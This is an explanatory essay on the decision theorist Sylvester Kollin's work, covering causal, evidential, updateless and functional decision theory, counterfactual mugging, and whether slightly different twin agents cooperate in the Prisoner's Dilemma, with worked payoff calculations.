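# Sylvester Kollin on Updatelessness and Cooperation Between Similar Agents

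## Sylvester Kollin's writings and the decision theory they assume

Sylvester Kollin is a philosopher who works on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will bring about. He describes himself as a PhD student in practical philosophy at Stockholm University, writing a dissertation on decisions under severe uncertainty and under unawareness, which means not having thought of some possibility that matters. An older profile on the Effective Altruism Forum describes him as a maths undergraduate interested in decision theory. He has had ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that tries to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, since at least 2022. That year he was one of its nine Summer Research Fellows and published two posts on decision theory in connection with the fellowship, according to CLR's *Annual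 Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022). In September 2025, *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) listed him under Stockholm University and noted that part of the work took place at CLR.

Most of his writing on decision theory appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. In the titles below, FDT, CDT and EDT stand for functional, causal and evidential decision theory, three rival accounts of rational choice.

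- *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022). Kollin argues that two agents who each approximate the same ideal theory in their own way can still cooperate if they treat their choices as evidence about each other, and will probably fail to if they don't.
- *FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT* (29 September 2022). Theories that disagree about what an agent is, he argues, do not face the same decision problem, so their winnings tell us little about which is better.
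- *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), with Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton of CLR. The three ask what an agent should do about a commitment it made before it had thought of everything relevant.
- *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty*. This is a list of twists, "not to be taken all too seriously", on a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

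*Bracketing Cluelessness*, his most recent major paper, is about whether someone who cares about all the consequences of an act may set aside the ones they have no idea how to weigh. This is more a question of ethics than of decision theory, with its problems about predictors and twins. His LessWrong posts are more technical and require a lot of background knowledge, starting with a dispute that goes back to the 1970s.

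### Causal and evidential expected utility

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that an agent should give each option's possible outcomes a utility (a number for how good the outcome is) and pick the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. They disagree about which probability to use.

For EDT the weight is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of outcome *o* given that one does act *a*:

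EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

For CDT it is the probability that *o* would come about if one were to do *a*, holding fixed everything the act has no causal influence over. One common notation, from work on causal graphs, marks the act as an intervention:

CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × u(*o*)

The two numbers are usually the same, because an act is usually evidence only for the things it causes. They differ when the act is evidence for something it does not cause. For instance, your choice can be evidence of what a very similar person is choosing in another room, even though it has no effect on that person.

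Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use exactly this case as their opening example. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's own payoffs, with dollars standing in for utility, are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
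|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent follows CDT and thinks the twin will cooperate with probability *p*. Her act has no effect on the twin, so *p* is the same whatever she does. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p*. Defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which equals 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way and also defects, so each leaves with $1,000.

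An agent who follows EDT uses a different *p* for each row, because her own choice is evidence about her twin's. If she cooperates, her twin almost certainly cooperates too, so cooperating is worth about $1,000,000. If she defects, the twin almost certainly defects too, so defecting is worth about $1,000. She therefore cooperates. The twin doesn't have to be perfect. If *q* is the probability that the two choices match, whichever she makes, cooperating is worth 1,000,000*q* and defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*. Because the stakes are so lopsided, cooperating is worth more whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip.

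The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing in it otherwise. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist takes both because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

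EDT looks like the obvious choice in these cases for anyone who wants to end up rich, but the standard case against it is the Smoking Lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who follows EDT should then give up smoking if lighting up raises her probability of having the lesion by even about a tenth of a percentage point. That seems silly, since giving up smoking cannot remove a lesion.

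Kollin does not accept that EDT has this consequence. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kollin relies on the "tickle defence" of the philosophers Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed. The lesion presumably works by producing a desire to smoke. Once the agent notices this desire, she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. If the lesion bypasses her beliefs and desires, then she was never really choosing whether to smoke. This seems a good reply, but Yudkowsky and Soares note in a footnote that a version of EDT built on the tickle defence can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also to cooperate with her twin has to explain why introspection stops her choice from being further evidence in the first case but not in the second. The most promising answer is probably that the twin shares her whole course of reasoning, including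 the last step, which she cannot observe before she takes it.

### Counterfactual mugging and updatelessness

Causalists and evidentialists usually both assume that one should choose given everything one now knows. The counterfactual mugging thought experiment challenges this assumption.

Someone trustworthy, and very good at predicting what the agent would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, she works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and if so hands over $1,000. Before the toss, being the sort of agent who pays is worth

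½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and being the sort who refuses is worth nothing. Now suppose that the coin has landed heads and the agent knows it. Paying means losing $100. Refusing means losing nothing, and the $1,000 belongs to a course of events that did not happen. CDT and EDT give the same answer here, because once the agent has updated on heads there is no further evidence, and no further effect, for them to disagree about. Both say to keep the money. Yet an agent of either kind, if she could sign a binding contract before the toss, would sign up to pay.

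An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by her prior, the probabilities she held before the evidence came in. A policy here is a complete set of instructions for what to do after each thing she might observe. She carries it out even if she never bound herself to it and has since learned something that would now favour another act. She still learns from evidence. If a coin lands heads, she knows that it did, and her policy may tell her to do quite different things after heads and after tails. But she doesn't re-rank the policies using only the branch she finds herself in.

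The $450 depends heavily on the agent's prior. If she had initially assigned heads probability *h*, paying would have been worth 1,000 − 1,100*h* dollars, which is negative when *h* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Two updateless agents with different priors can therefore respond differently to the same request, each correctly given her own prior.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the foundations of agency, distinguishes cases by who benefits from updatelessness. In some problems, the updateless agent gains in the situation she is actually in. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before she chooses. If she lets the result influence her, she takes both boxes, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. An agent who reasons as though she had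 not yet done the calculation takes only the closed box and finds the million in it. Demski calls this "all-upside" updatelessness. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the agent who pays is left poorer, while the benefit goes to a possible self who she no longer believes exists. Mixed-upside updatelessness is much harder to defend to someone who does not already find it intuitive.

An agent can also be updateless about one thing and not another. One puzzle in *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* combines the sleeper's coin toss with a request for money, as in counterfactual mugging. A commenter pointed out that the sleeper could decline to update on being awake, on being asked to pay, or on both, and that these choices seem to lead to different advice about whether to pay.

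### Updateless and functional decision theory

Two decision theories have updatelessness built in. The older is updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT treats the agent as an algorithm, which turns inputs into outputs and may be running in several places at once, including inside a predictor's head. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, so it pays in counterfactual mugging.

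Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they name Dai's work among its forerunners. In their account, a CDT agent asks which of her physical acts would cause the best outcome, and an EDT agent asks which act would be the best news. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best, taking into account everywhere the function runs.

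Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one gives 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, provided it works. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence", meaning that two physical systems depend on the same function because both compute it. The FDT agent facing her twin reasons that they are both running the same reasoning. If it ends in cooperation they each get $1,000,000, and if it ends in defection they each get $1,000, so she cooperates. She also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor in effect has a copy of her decision function in mind. And she smokes in the Smoking Lesion, because the lesion does not compute anything about her. The main argument for the theory is that it gives both of these last two answers, while the usual versions of CDT and EDT each give only one.

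Comparing outputs is awkward because the agent has to ask what would follow if her function gave an output that may be logically impossible. This is a logical counterfactual, like asking what the world would be like if 6,288 + 1,048 did not equal 7,336. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to evaluate logical counterfactuals. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a second paper on FDT, concedes that a full specification of the theory will need a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and of what makes two algorithms similar.

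Most academic philosophers remain unconvinced by functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a philosophy journal and later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors, who had already been through one round, rejected the paper. Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong, which he treats as separate from its poor reception.

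UDT and FDT are similar enough that people, including Kollin, often use the names interchangeably, but one difference matters for his work. FDT in its usual form handles the logical supposition the way CDT handles a physical one, by intervening on a node in a causal graph. Dai does not endorse that approach, and *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* cites an early comment suggesting that he first thought of UDT in evidential terms, using conditional probability.

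### Garrabrant's three axes

With so many theories about, it helps to have a map. Kollin takes his from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested it in a discussion of decision theory between MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Garrabrant's idea was that a decision theory answers three separate yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the agent weigh outcomes by conditional probabilities or by causal-style counterfactuals? This is the old quarrel between EDT and CDT.
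2. Does she choose from her updated beliefs or from her prior? Counterfactual mugging turns on this one.
3. Is the agent a particular physical object, or is she an algorithm? Kollin calls an answer to this an agent ontology.

Two answers to each question make eight theories, some of which have familiar names.

| | Agent as physical object | Agent as algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, updating | CDT | Timeless decision theory |
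| Conditionals, updating | EDT | Evidential timeless decision theory |
| Counterfactuals, updateless | Updateless CDT | FDT, or UCDT |
| Conditionals, updateless | Updateless EDT | UEDT |

Timeless decision theory is an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky. UCDT and UEDT are Kollin's labels for the causal and evidential forms of updateless decision theory, and he uses the case of imperfect twins to argue for UEDT over UCDT.

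The map is a simplification, and someone could reasonably doubt that the third question belongs with the other two. The first two are about how to choose, while the third is about what is doing the choosing, and a person might settle it for reasons unrelated to decisions. CDT and FDT differ on both the second and third questions, so when their answers to a puzzle differ, it takes some work to find out which difference is responsible. Kollin's objection to comparing them directly starts from this difficulty.

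## Comparing functional decision theory with its rivals, and whether updatelessness is rational

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely by putting followers of CDT, EDT and FDT through the same dilemmas and comparing their winnings, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the other main paper on FDT, does much the same. Kollin's 2022 post on comparability argues that comparing winnings can't show that treating the agent as an algorithm is the better view. He leaves open that it may be, and he isn't defending CDT or EDT.

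### The case for judging theories by results

Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by "utility achieved", the average utility they expect an agent following it to get if she faces a problem repeatedly. By this measure FDT beats CDT in Newcomb's problem and EDT in the Smoking Lesion. It beats both in Parfit's hitchhiker, where an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, which the driver cannot enforce. Being left to die costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT gain nothing by paying. They know this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, so she usually lives. If the driver errs 1% of the time in either direction, the payer's expected loss is about $11,000 and the non-payer's is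 $990,000.

They argue that this settles what is rational because everyone, including a defender of CDT, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. It would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one we had to hide from our children. They add that a CDT agent, given the chance, would modify herself to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind.

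A decision problem can be rigged in favour of any theory. A predictor could reward only agents who choose the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make this a good way to decide in general. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor responds to whether the agent takes one box, not to how she decides. But they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent is always punished and a CDT agent may not be.

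Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, questions what "depends" means. If evidential dependence matters, EDT will often do better. A causal decision theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz finds no neutral criterion by which FDT always wins.

### Kollin's argument from what an agent is

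Kollin's objection concerns the problems themselves. It runs as follows:

1. FDT treats the agent as an algorithm, while CDT and EDT in their usual forms treat her as a particular physical thing.
2. A decision problem contains at least one agent, so what the problem is depends partly on what an agent is.
3. FDT and its rivals therefore face different decision problems, even when the story is the same.
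4. To compare how well two theories do, we need a problem that both of them face.
5. We have no such problem here, so "FDT outperforms CDT" has no clear meaning.

Kollin's main example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. On the physical view, the twins are two agents in two rooms with correlated choices. On the algorithmic view, twins who run the same algorithm are one agent in two places, who chooses for both, so cooperation follows almost immediately. Updatelessness plays no part, because neither twin learns anything before choosing. Kollin compares the disagreement between these views to one between two hedonistic utilitarians, who both want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible and disagree only about which beings are conscious. They will often give different advice, but we can't learn anything about ethics from the difference.

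The claim that the theories share no problem seems too strong, because one can describe the twins' situation without deciding what an agent is. Two bodies are in two rooms, each presses a button, and the payments depend on the buttons. Anyone could run this and count the money. The difficulty is choosing which runs to compare. Two FDT agents leave with $1,000,000 each and two CDT agents with $1,000 each, but this comparison changes the twin along with the agent. A causal decision theorist will insist that her choice is measured only by comparing runs in which the twin does the same thing. If the twin cooperates in both runs, a defector gets $1,001,000 and a cooperator gets $1,000,000.

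Kollin cites a related argument by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, and that choosing a metric is probably as hard as choosing a theory. Kollin treats this as separate from his own point. Oesterheld's argument is probably the better one, since it applies even to theories that share an account of what an agent is, such as ordinary CDT and EDT.

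His other example is the Smoking Lesion, where FDT supposedly beats EDT. Kollin argues that FDT loses this advantage if the evidentialist also thinks of herself as an algorithm. The correlation between smoking and cancer comes from the general population. An agent who smokes because her decision theory tells her to belongs to a different group, so her smoking isn't evidence that she has the lesion, and she should smoke. The FDT agent gets the same answer from a causal diagram with an extra node for her decision procedure. But Kollin says that node describes how the world is arranged, and an evidentialist can use it too.

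The correlation would return if the lesion made people adopt EDT in the first place, but Kollin regards that problem as unfair and uninteresting. He also accepts the tickle defence. He does mention that the causal side may keep its advantage in Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty logic. Evidentialists supposedly go wrong there even when they think of themselves as algorithms.

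### Genetic decision theory and the tournament

A defender of FDT could accept all this and say that the comparisons were really between views of what an agent is. If people who think of themselves as algorithms end up richer, that is a reason to think of oneself as an algorithm.

Kollin replies by inventing a rival, genetic decision theory (GDT), which works like FDT except that it identifies an agent with her genetic material. Identical twins then count as a single agent. If one cooperates, the other does too, so on this view it is better to cooperate. GDT "outperforms" CDT in the same way that FDT does, but that is no reason to conclude that we are our genes. The good result comes entirely from GDT's definition of an agent, and nobody has given a reason to accept that definition.

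Commenters objected that the genetic view makes false predictions, since identical twins often choose differently. If a GDT agent plays against a genetic twin who follows CDT, she cooperates, the twin defects, and she gets nothing. So views of the agent can be tested objectively by whether their predictions are true, and the genetic view fails. One commenter thought that CDT agents fail this test as well, because in Newcomb's problem they wrongly believe that the predictor has no copy of them in its head.

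Kollin agreed that the genetic view is a bad one. He had raised it to show that choosing between views of the agent by performance leads to absurd results, and the commenter was now choosing by accuracy instead. But he denied that the CDT agent is deluded. She may know that the predictor has a copy of her and ignore the copy because she has no causal influence on it.

The reductio is weaker than Kollin suggests. GDT does well only by its own reckoning and loses actual money to an actual twin, so the reductio has no force against someone who counts actual money. Still, accuracy doesn't give the commenter what they wanted either, because it rules out the genetic view without favouring the algorithmic view over the physical one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent whose factual beliefs are all correct. Death predicts perfectly whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent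 knows that Death will be waiting in whichever city it chooses. On their account, the mistake is in the suppositions the agent uses to choose, in which it changes city and Death does not. So two people can agree on every prediction and still disagree about which suppositions should guide a choice.

Another commenter suggested a tournament like the ones Robert Axelrod ran between strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Followers of each theory would be released into a simulated world full of predictors, police and potential rescuers to see who wins. *FDT in an evolutionary environment* does something similar, with FDT competing directly against other theories. But the winner depends on which problems are common in the simulated world. Kollin accepted this point when a different commenter made it. He said that counterfactual muggings would favour FDT agents in the long run, but that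 these agents would end up worse off in a world full of "Procreation" problems. In these, an agent must decide whether to have children who will make her miserable, knowing that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent has the children, because if her algorithm gave the other answer she would probably not exist.

Kollin added that if FDT agents did win the tournament, this would only be because the algorithmic view is arguably more accurate, since it implies that an agent's twin will choose as she does. That seems to be a slip, because a CDT agent can also know that her twin will choose as she does, as he had just pointed out about Newcomb's problem.

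Kollin proposes choosing a view of the agent on other grounds, then comparing decision theories within that view. He thinks we can probably make that choice, though he doesn't make it himself. One reason to view agents as algorithms is that agency may be a high-level phenomenon that a purely physical description is too fine-grained to capture. A reason to view them as physical objects is that moving from physics to logic raises hard problems, such as how to be uncertain about logical truths. Someone who can't decide between the two views should treat FDT and updateless CDT as the same decision theory.

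### Three questions about updatelessness

If everyone agrees about what an agent is, FDT and CDT differ only in updatelessness. The formal definitions support this, because Yudkowsky and Soares list just two differences between the theories. The first is whether the agent supposes a change in her function's output or in her physical act, which is Kollin's difference over agents. The second is how she treats an observation. A CDT agent updates her probabilities on it, while an FDT agent asks what her function should output when given that observation, and allows that she might never have observed it if the output were different.

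Their blackmail example shows how much this can cost. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts payment. An agent who would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse gets blackmailed 0.09% of the time, for an expected loss of $900. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it the full $1,000,000. It would pay if the chance of a mistake were above 0.1%.

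Is that rational? In a LessWrong exchange with Wei Dai, Kollin says that people tend to run together three questions here, following a distinction he credits to Elliott Thornley between normative, constructive and descriptive decision theory:

- Is updatelessness normatively compelling, so that an agent who lacks it is making a mistake?
- Should we build AI systems that have it?
- Will some agents, such as advanced AIs, commit themselves to it?

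He expects the answers to differ. This seems right, and it weakens the argument about the beloved daughter. A parent can hope that her daughter is disposed to refuse blackmailers, and an engineer can build that disposition into a machine, while both think that refusing is a mistake once the letter has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave as though one had. Causal decision theorists reject that inference. Some, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind her future self against doing what will then be rational.

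Part of the dispute may be over what decision theory is for. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academic decision theorists' lack of interest in LessWrong's theories to a semantic disagreement about what the project is.

### The exchange with Wei Dai

Dai asked why academic philosophers showed so little interest in UDT and hadn't reinvented it. Kollin answered that UDT isn't a sufficiently rigorous proposal and has no published paper, and that philosophers already had similar ideas. The oldest he mentions is Edward McClennen's resolute choice, from 1990. As Kollin describes it, a resolute agent ranks plans in a problem that unfolds over time as she would if she had to pick one plan at the start, and her favourite plan doesn't change along the way. This is more permissive than updatelessness because it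 doesn't require her to rank plans by expected utility on her prior. It seems to Kollin that most philosophers find resolute choice irrational or senseless, at least as a rule based on preferences.

Kollin takes the causal and evidential versions of Christopher Meacham's 2010 cohesive decision theory to be, more or less, updateless versions of causal and evidential decision theory. He thinks that combining Meacham's theory with a version of causal decision theory that Wolfgang Spohn published in 2012 would give roughly functional decision theory. But philosophers don't seem to discuss Meacham's theory much. Kollin suggests that this is because Meacham used it mainly to refute a claim about agents who can't bind themselves, and mentioned its independent interest only in a footnote.

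Dai accepted the match with Meacham but pointed out that cohesive decision theory lacks the view of the agent as an algorithm. He was puzzled that nobody in academia seemed to regard combining that view with updatelessness as the most promising direction. Kollin asked what was so special about the combination, since decision theories can differ in many other ways. He also said that he had not seen a good argument that paying in counterfactual mugging is rational.

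Dai called the case an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer, and said he was more certain that we should build AIs that pay. He also conceded that nobody has found a rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems, and described it more as a direction to explore than as a good decision theory. So the two are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. They disagree mostly about whether philosophers should spend more time on the puzzles UDT raises.

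Dai's most useful contribution is to explain why updateless advice can look so bizarre. His example is Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A nearly infallible predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one, and a note says that she made this prediction and planted the bomb. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death, because agents with that policy save $100 and almost never face a bomb.

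Dai thinks the intuition against this has some merit, because humans seem to have indexical values. We each care about what happens to ourselves, not just about how things go across all the people we might have been. The utility function in UDT scores whole worlds and cannot mark one person as "me". Dai says this assumption was implicit and not entirely intentional, and that it's unclear how to drop it while keeping what is attractive about updatelessness. He is unsure whether indexical values are justified, but thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in AIs. If he is right, a selfish person and a machine with no special concern for itself could have good reason to respond differently to the same counterfactual mugging.

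### Sleeping Counterfact

Someone who accepts updatelessness still has to say which updates to skip. Sleeping Counterfact, a puzzle from *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty*, shows how much this choice can matter. Researchers toss a coin and wake a sleeper once after heads and twice after tails, and she remembers no earlier waking. At each tails waking, they ask her for $100. At the heads waking, they give her $250 if a perfect predictor foresaw that she would have paid both times had the coin landed tails. She wakes, they ask her for the $100, and she must decide whether to pay.

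Since she can't tell the tails wakings apart, she presumably does the same at both, and paying costs $200 in all. Many philosophers think that on waking she should lower her probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. Being asked for money then proves that the coin landed tails. The value of paying depends on how much of this she takes into account:

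| What she updates on | Probability of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | ½ × $250 − ½ × $200 = $25 |
| Being awake | 1/3 | ⅓ × $250 − ⅔ × $200 = −$50 |
| Being awake and being asked to pay | 0 | −$200 |

The calculations in the top two rows come from a comment on the puzzle. The −$50 is suspect, though, because it counts the two tails wakings twice, once in the probability of 2/3 for tails and again in the $200. If we count only the $100 paid at each tails waking, paying is worth ⅓ × $250 − ⅔ × $100, or about $17 per waking. The experiment has one and a half wakings on average, which brings the total back to $25. An agent who updates on being awake can therefore still agree with one who updates on nothing, provided she doesn't count her choice at the other waking as part of her current decision. An evidentialist will find that condition hard to accept, since she cooperates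 with her twin because she treats her choice as evidence about what others like her will do.

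## Cooperation between similar but not identical agents

Followers of EDT and FDT both cooperate with an exact copy of themselves. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Kollin argues that they part ways once the copy is slightly inexact, as any real opponent would be. He compares UCDT, the usual reading of FDT, with its evidential counterpart, UEDT. For a policy π, with probabilities taken from the agent's prior:

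UCDT: value of π = Σ P(*o* | do(my algorithm outputs π)) × u(*o*)

UEDT: value of π = Σ P(*o* | my algorithm outputs π) × u(*o*)

These formulas replace the physical act in CDT and EDT with an algorithm's output. A UCDT agent supposes that her algorithm outputs π and changes only what follows from that output. A UEDT agent also changes her beliefs about anything the output is evidence for.

### Two approximations of one ideal

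Kollin starts from the fact that nobody can follow an ideal updateless theory exactly. That would require comparing every policy across every possible world, so real agents sample some scenarios and use rules of thumb where planning gets too hard. Two agents who aim at the same ideal will probably approximate it differently. Kollin pictures a decision theory as an enormous table that lists an action for every situation, so two approximations that differ in even one entry are different algorithms.

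Kollin's diagram of two such agents in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma has an arrow from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, and another from each approximation to that agent's choice. No arrow connects the two approximations. When a UCDT agent supposes that her approximation outputs "cooperate", her own choice changes but her twin's does not. She therefore defects for the same reason a CDT agent does, and so does her twin.

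Given the same diagram, a UEDT agent instead reasons that if her approximation favours cooperating, this is some evidence that the ideal theory does too, and therefore that her twin's approximation does. She cooperates if this evidence is strong enough.

Kollin admits that he has no strong argument for drawing the arrows from the ideal theory to the approximations, and that he is unsure what causation between logical statements means. His rough idea is that A logically causes B if one encounters A first when proving things and uses it to prove B. But defenders of FDT need some account of this too. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent cooperates because her opponent runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm", and Kollin thinks the paper doesn't explain why a close approximation should be enough.

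Kollin compares UCDT's cooperation to a trick that would let even CDT agents cooperate. Suppose a CDT agent decides that any perfect physical copy of her is her. She then chooses for both bodies and should cooperate. But if the two rooms are painted slightly different colours, the copies are no longer perfect and the cooperation ends. Kollin wouldn't count this cooperation as a point in favour of CDT. He thinks UCDT's cooperation is brittle in the same way, though less so, because one algorithm can run on different hardware.

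The same difficulty may arise in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is just a good psychologist, her prediction need not follow from the agent's algorithm, and a UCDT agent might take both boxes. If the predictor runs a simulation of the agent's approximation, even a rough one, the prediction does follow from the agent's output, and the agent takes one box.

### How similar is similar enough

Kollin gives no thresholds, so the ones calculated in this part are not his. They illustrate how much his argument depends on exact identity being improbable.

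Suppose a UCDT agent thinks there is a chance *r* that her twin runs exactly her algorithm. If so, her output settles both choices. If not, the twin cooperates with some probability *p* that her output doesn't affect. With the payoffs of the standard dilemma, cooperating is worth

1,000,000*r* + 1,000,000*p*(1 − *r*)

and defecting is worth

1,000*r* + (1,000,000*p* + 1,000)(1 − *r*).

The terms in *p* cancel, and cooperating is worth more whenever *r* is above 0.001. The stakes in that game are very lopsided. In a more ordinary game, an agent might get 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

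| | $1,000,000 game | 3, 2, 1, 0 game |
|---|---|---|
| UEDT agent cooperates if the chance of matching choices is above | 0.5005 | 0.75 |
| UCDT agent cooperates if the chance of an identical algorithm is above | 0.001 | 0.5 |

UCDT and UEDT agents need the same amount of dependence between the two choices, although their rows show different figures. If the choices match with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, her twin cooperates with probability *q* when she cooperates and 1 − *q* when she defects, a difference of 2*q* − 1. At the UEDT thresholds this difference is 0.001 and 0.5, the same as the figures for UCDT. The two agents disagree only about whether mere evidence counts towards the dependence.

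In the million-dollar game, a UCDT agent defects only if she thinks the chance that the two agents are exactly identical is below one in a thousand. Kollin considers whether this chance could be enough to make her cooperate, and replies that there are so many ways to approximate a theory, probably infinitely many, that the chance will be too small. That is plausible for two agents who developed separately, but much less plausible for two copies of one program. Also, even if infinitely many approximations are possible, it doesn't follow that agents are spread evenly over them.

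UEDT has its own difficulty, which is that cooperation can depend on how accurately the twins approximate the ideal theory. Suppose each twin's approximation gives the ideal recommendation 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, the twins' choices match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is enough for her to cooperate in both games. At 80% accuracy, the probability is 0.68, and she defects in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game.

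But suppose that accuracy is 90% and she is already 90% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. Her own choice is then weaker evidence about her twin's. Her twin cooperates with probability 0.89 if she cooperates and 0.50 if she defects, a difference of only 0.39, so she should defect in the 3, 2, 1, 0 game. If she is certain what the ideal theory recommends, her choice is no evidence about her twin's, and she should defect in both games. Kollin rules this out by assuming that nothing "screens off" the correlation, meaning that nothing the agent already knows makes her choice uninformative. This is a large assumption, because in this model an agent who becomes convinced that UEDT favours cooperation, perhaps by reading Kollin's post, has less reason to cooperate.

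### Attempts to rescue UCDT

Kollin considers a suggestion, which he credits to Oesterheld, that agents may only need to approximate in hard cases. The Prisoner's Dilemma is easy, so both twins might follow the ideal theory exactly there, and a UCDT agent would then be setting an output that they share. Kollin replies that the twins would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place, because they share the whole table for easy problems, and one different entry makes it a different table. They could avoid this requirement by treating each situation separately, which is a natural convention for both to settle on. But he doubts there is a straightforward way to do so when situations vary continuously, and he thinks important real decisions are rarely easy.

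This seems to be his weakest reply. If two agents both work out correctly what the ideal theory recommends in this dilemma, it's hard to see why a disagreement about some unrelated problem should matter. It matters only because Kollin treats an algorithm as one indivisible table. A commenter on the post objected more generally that Kollin takes the supposed rules of logical nodes too seriously. People add such nodes to a causal model to predict what happens when they make decisions, and different agents may reasonably build different models. On this view, a UCDT agent could give both twins a single node whenever doing so gives good predictions. But she would need a rule for when two programs are similar enough to share a node. If the rule is that their outputs are correlated, she is hard to distinguish from an evidentialist.

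Agents might also converge on a standard way of approximating. Kollin thinks this helps UEDT more than UCDT, because any convergence strengthens the correlation, while UCDT needs a convention precise enough to make the algorithms identical. An agent with more computing power than her twin would have to give up some accuracy to follow such a convention.

Agents might also start from simple principles rather than work down from an ideal. For example, two developers could each give an AI system some simple principles of choice and let the system refine them as it grows more capable. The correlation might then be low, and Kollin accepts that UEDT agents could fail to cooperate too. Training can shift a system's attitudes to decision theory. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, reinforcement learning in these dilemmas made the language model Kimi K2.6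 more favorable to CDT, even in abstract discussion.

The cleverest proposed solution, which Kollin credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for a UCDT agent to reason as if she were the ideal agent. She knows that her approximation and her twin's both derive from the ideal theory, so if she imagines setting that theory's output, she also affects her twin, to the extent that the twin's approximation is accurate. If both reason this way, it seems that both will cooperate.

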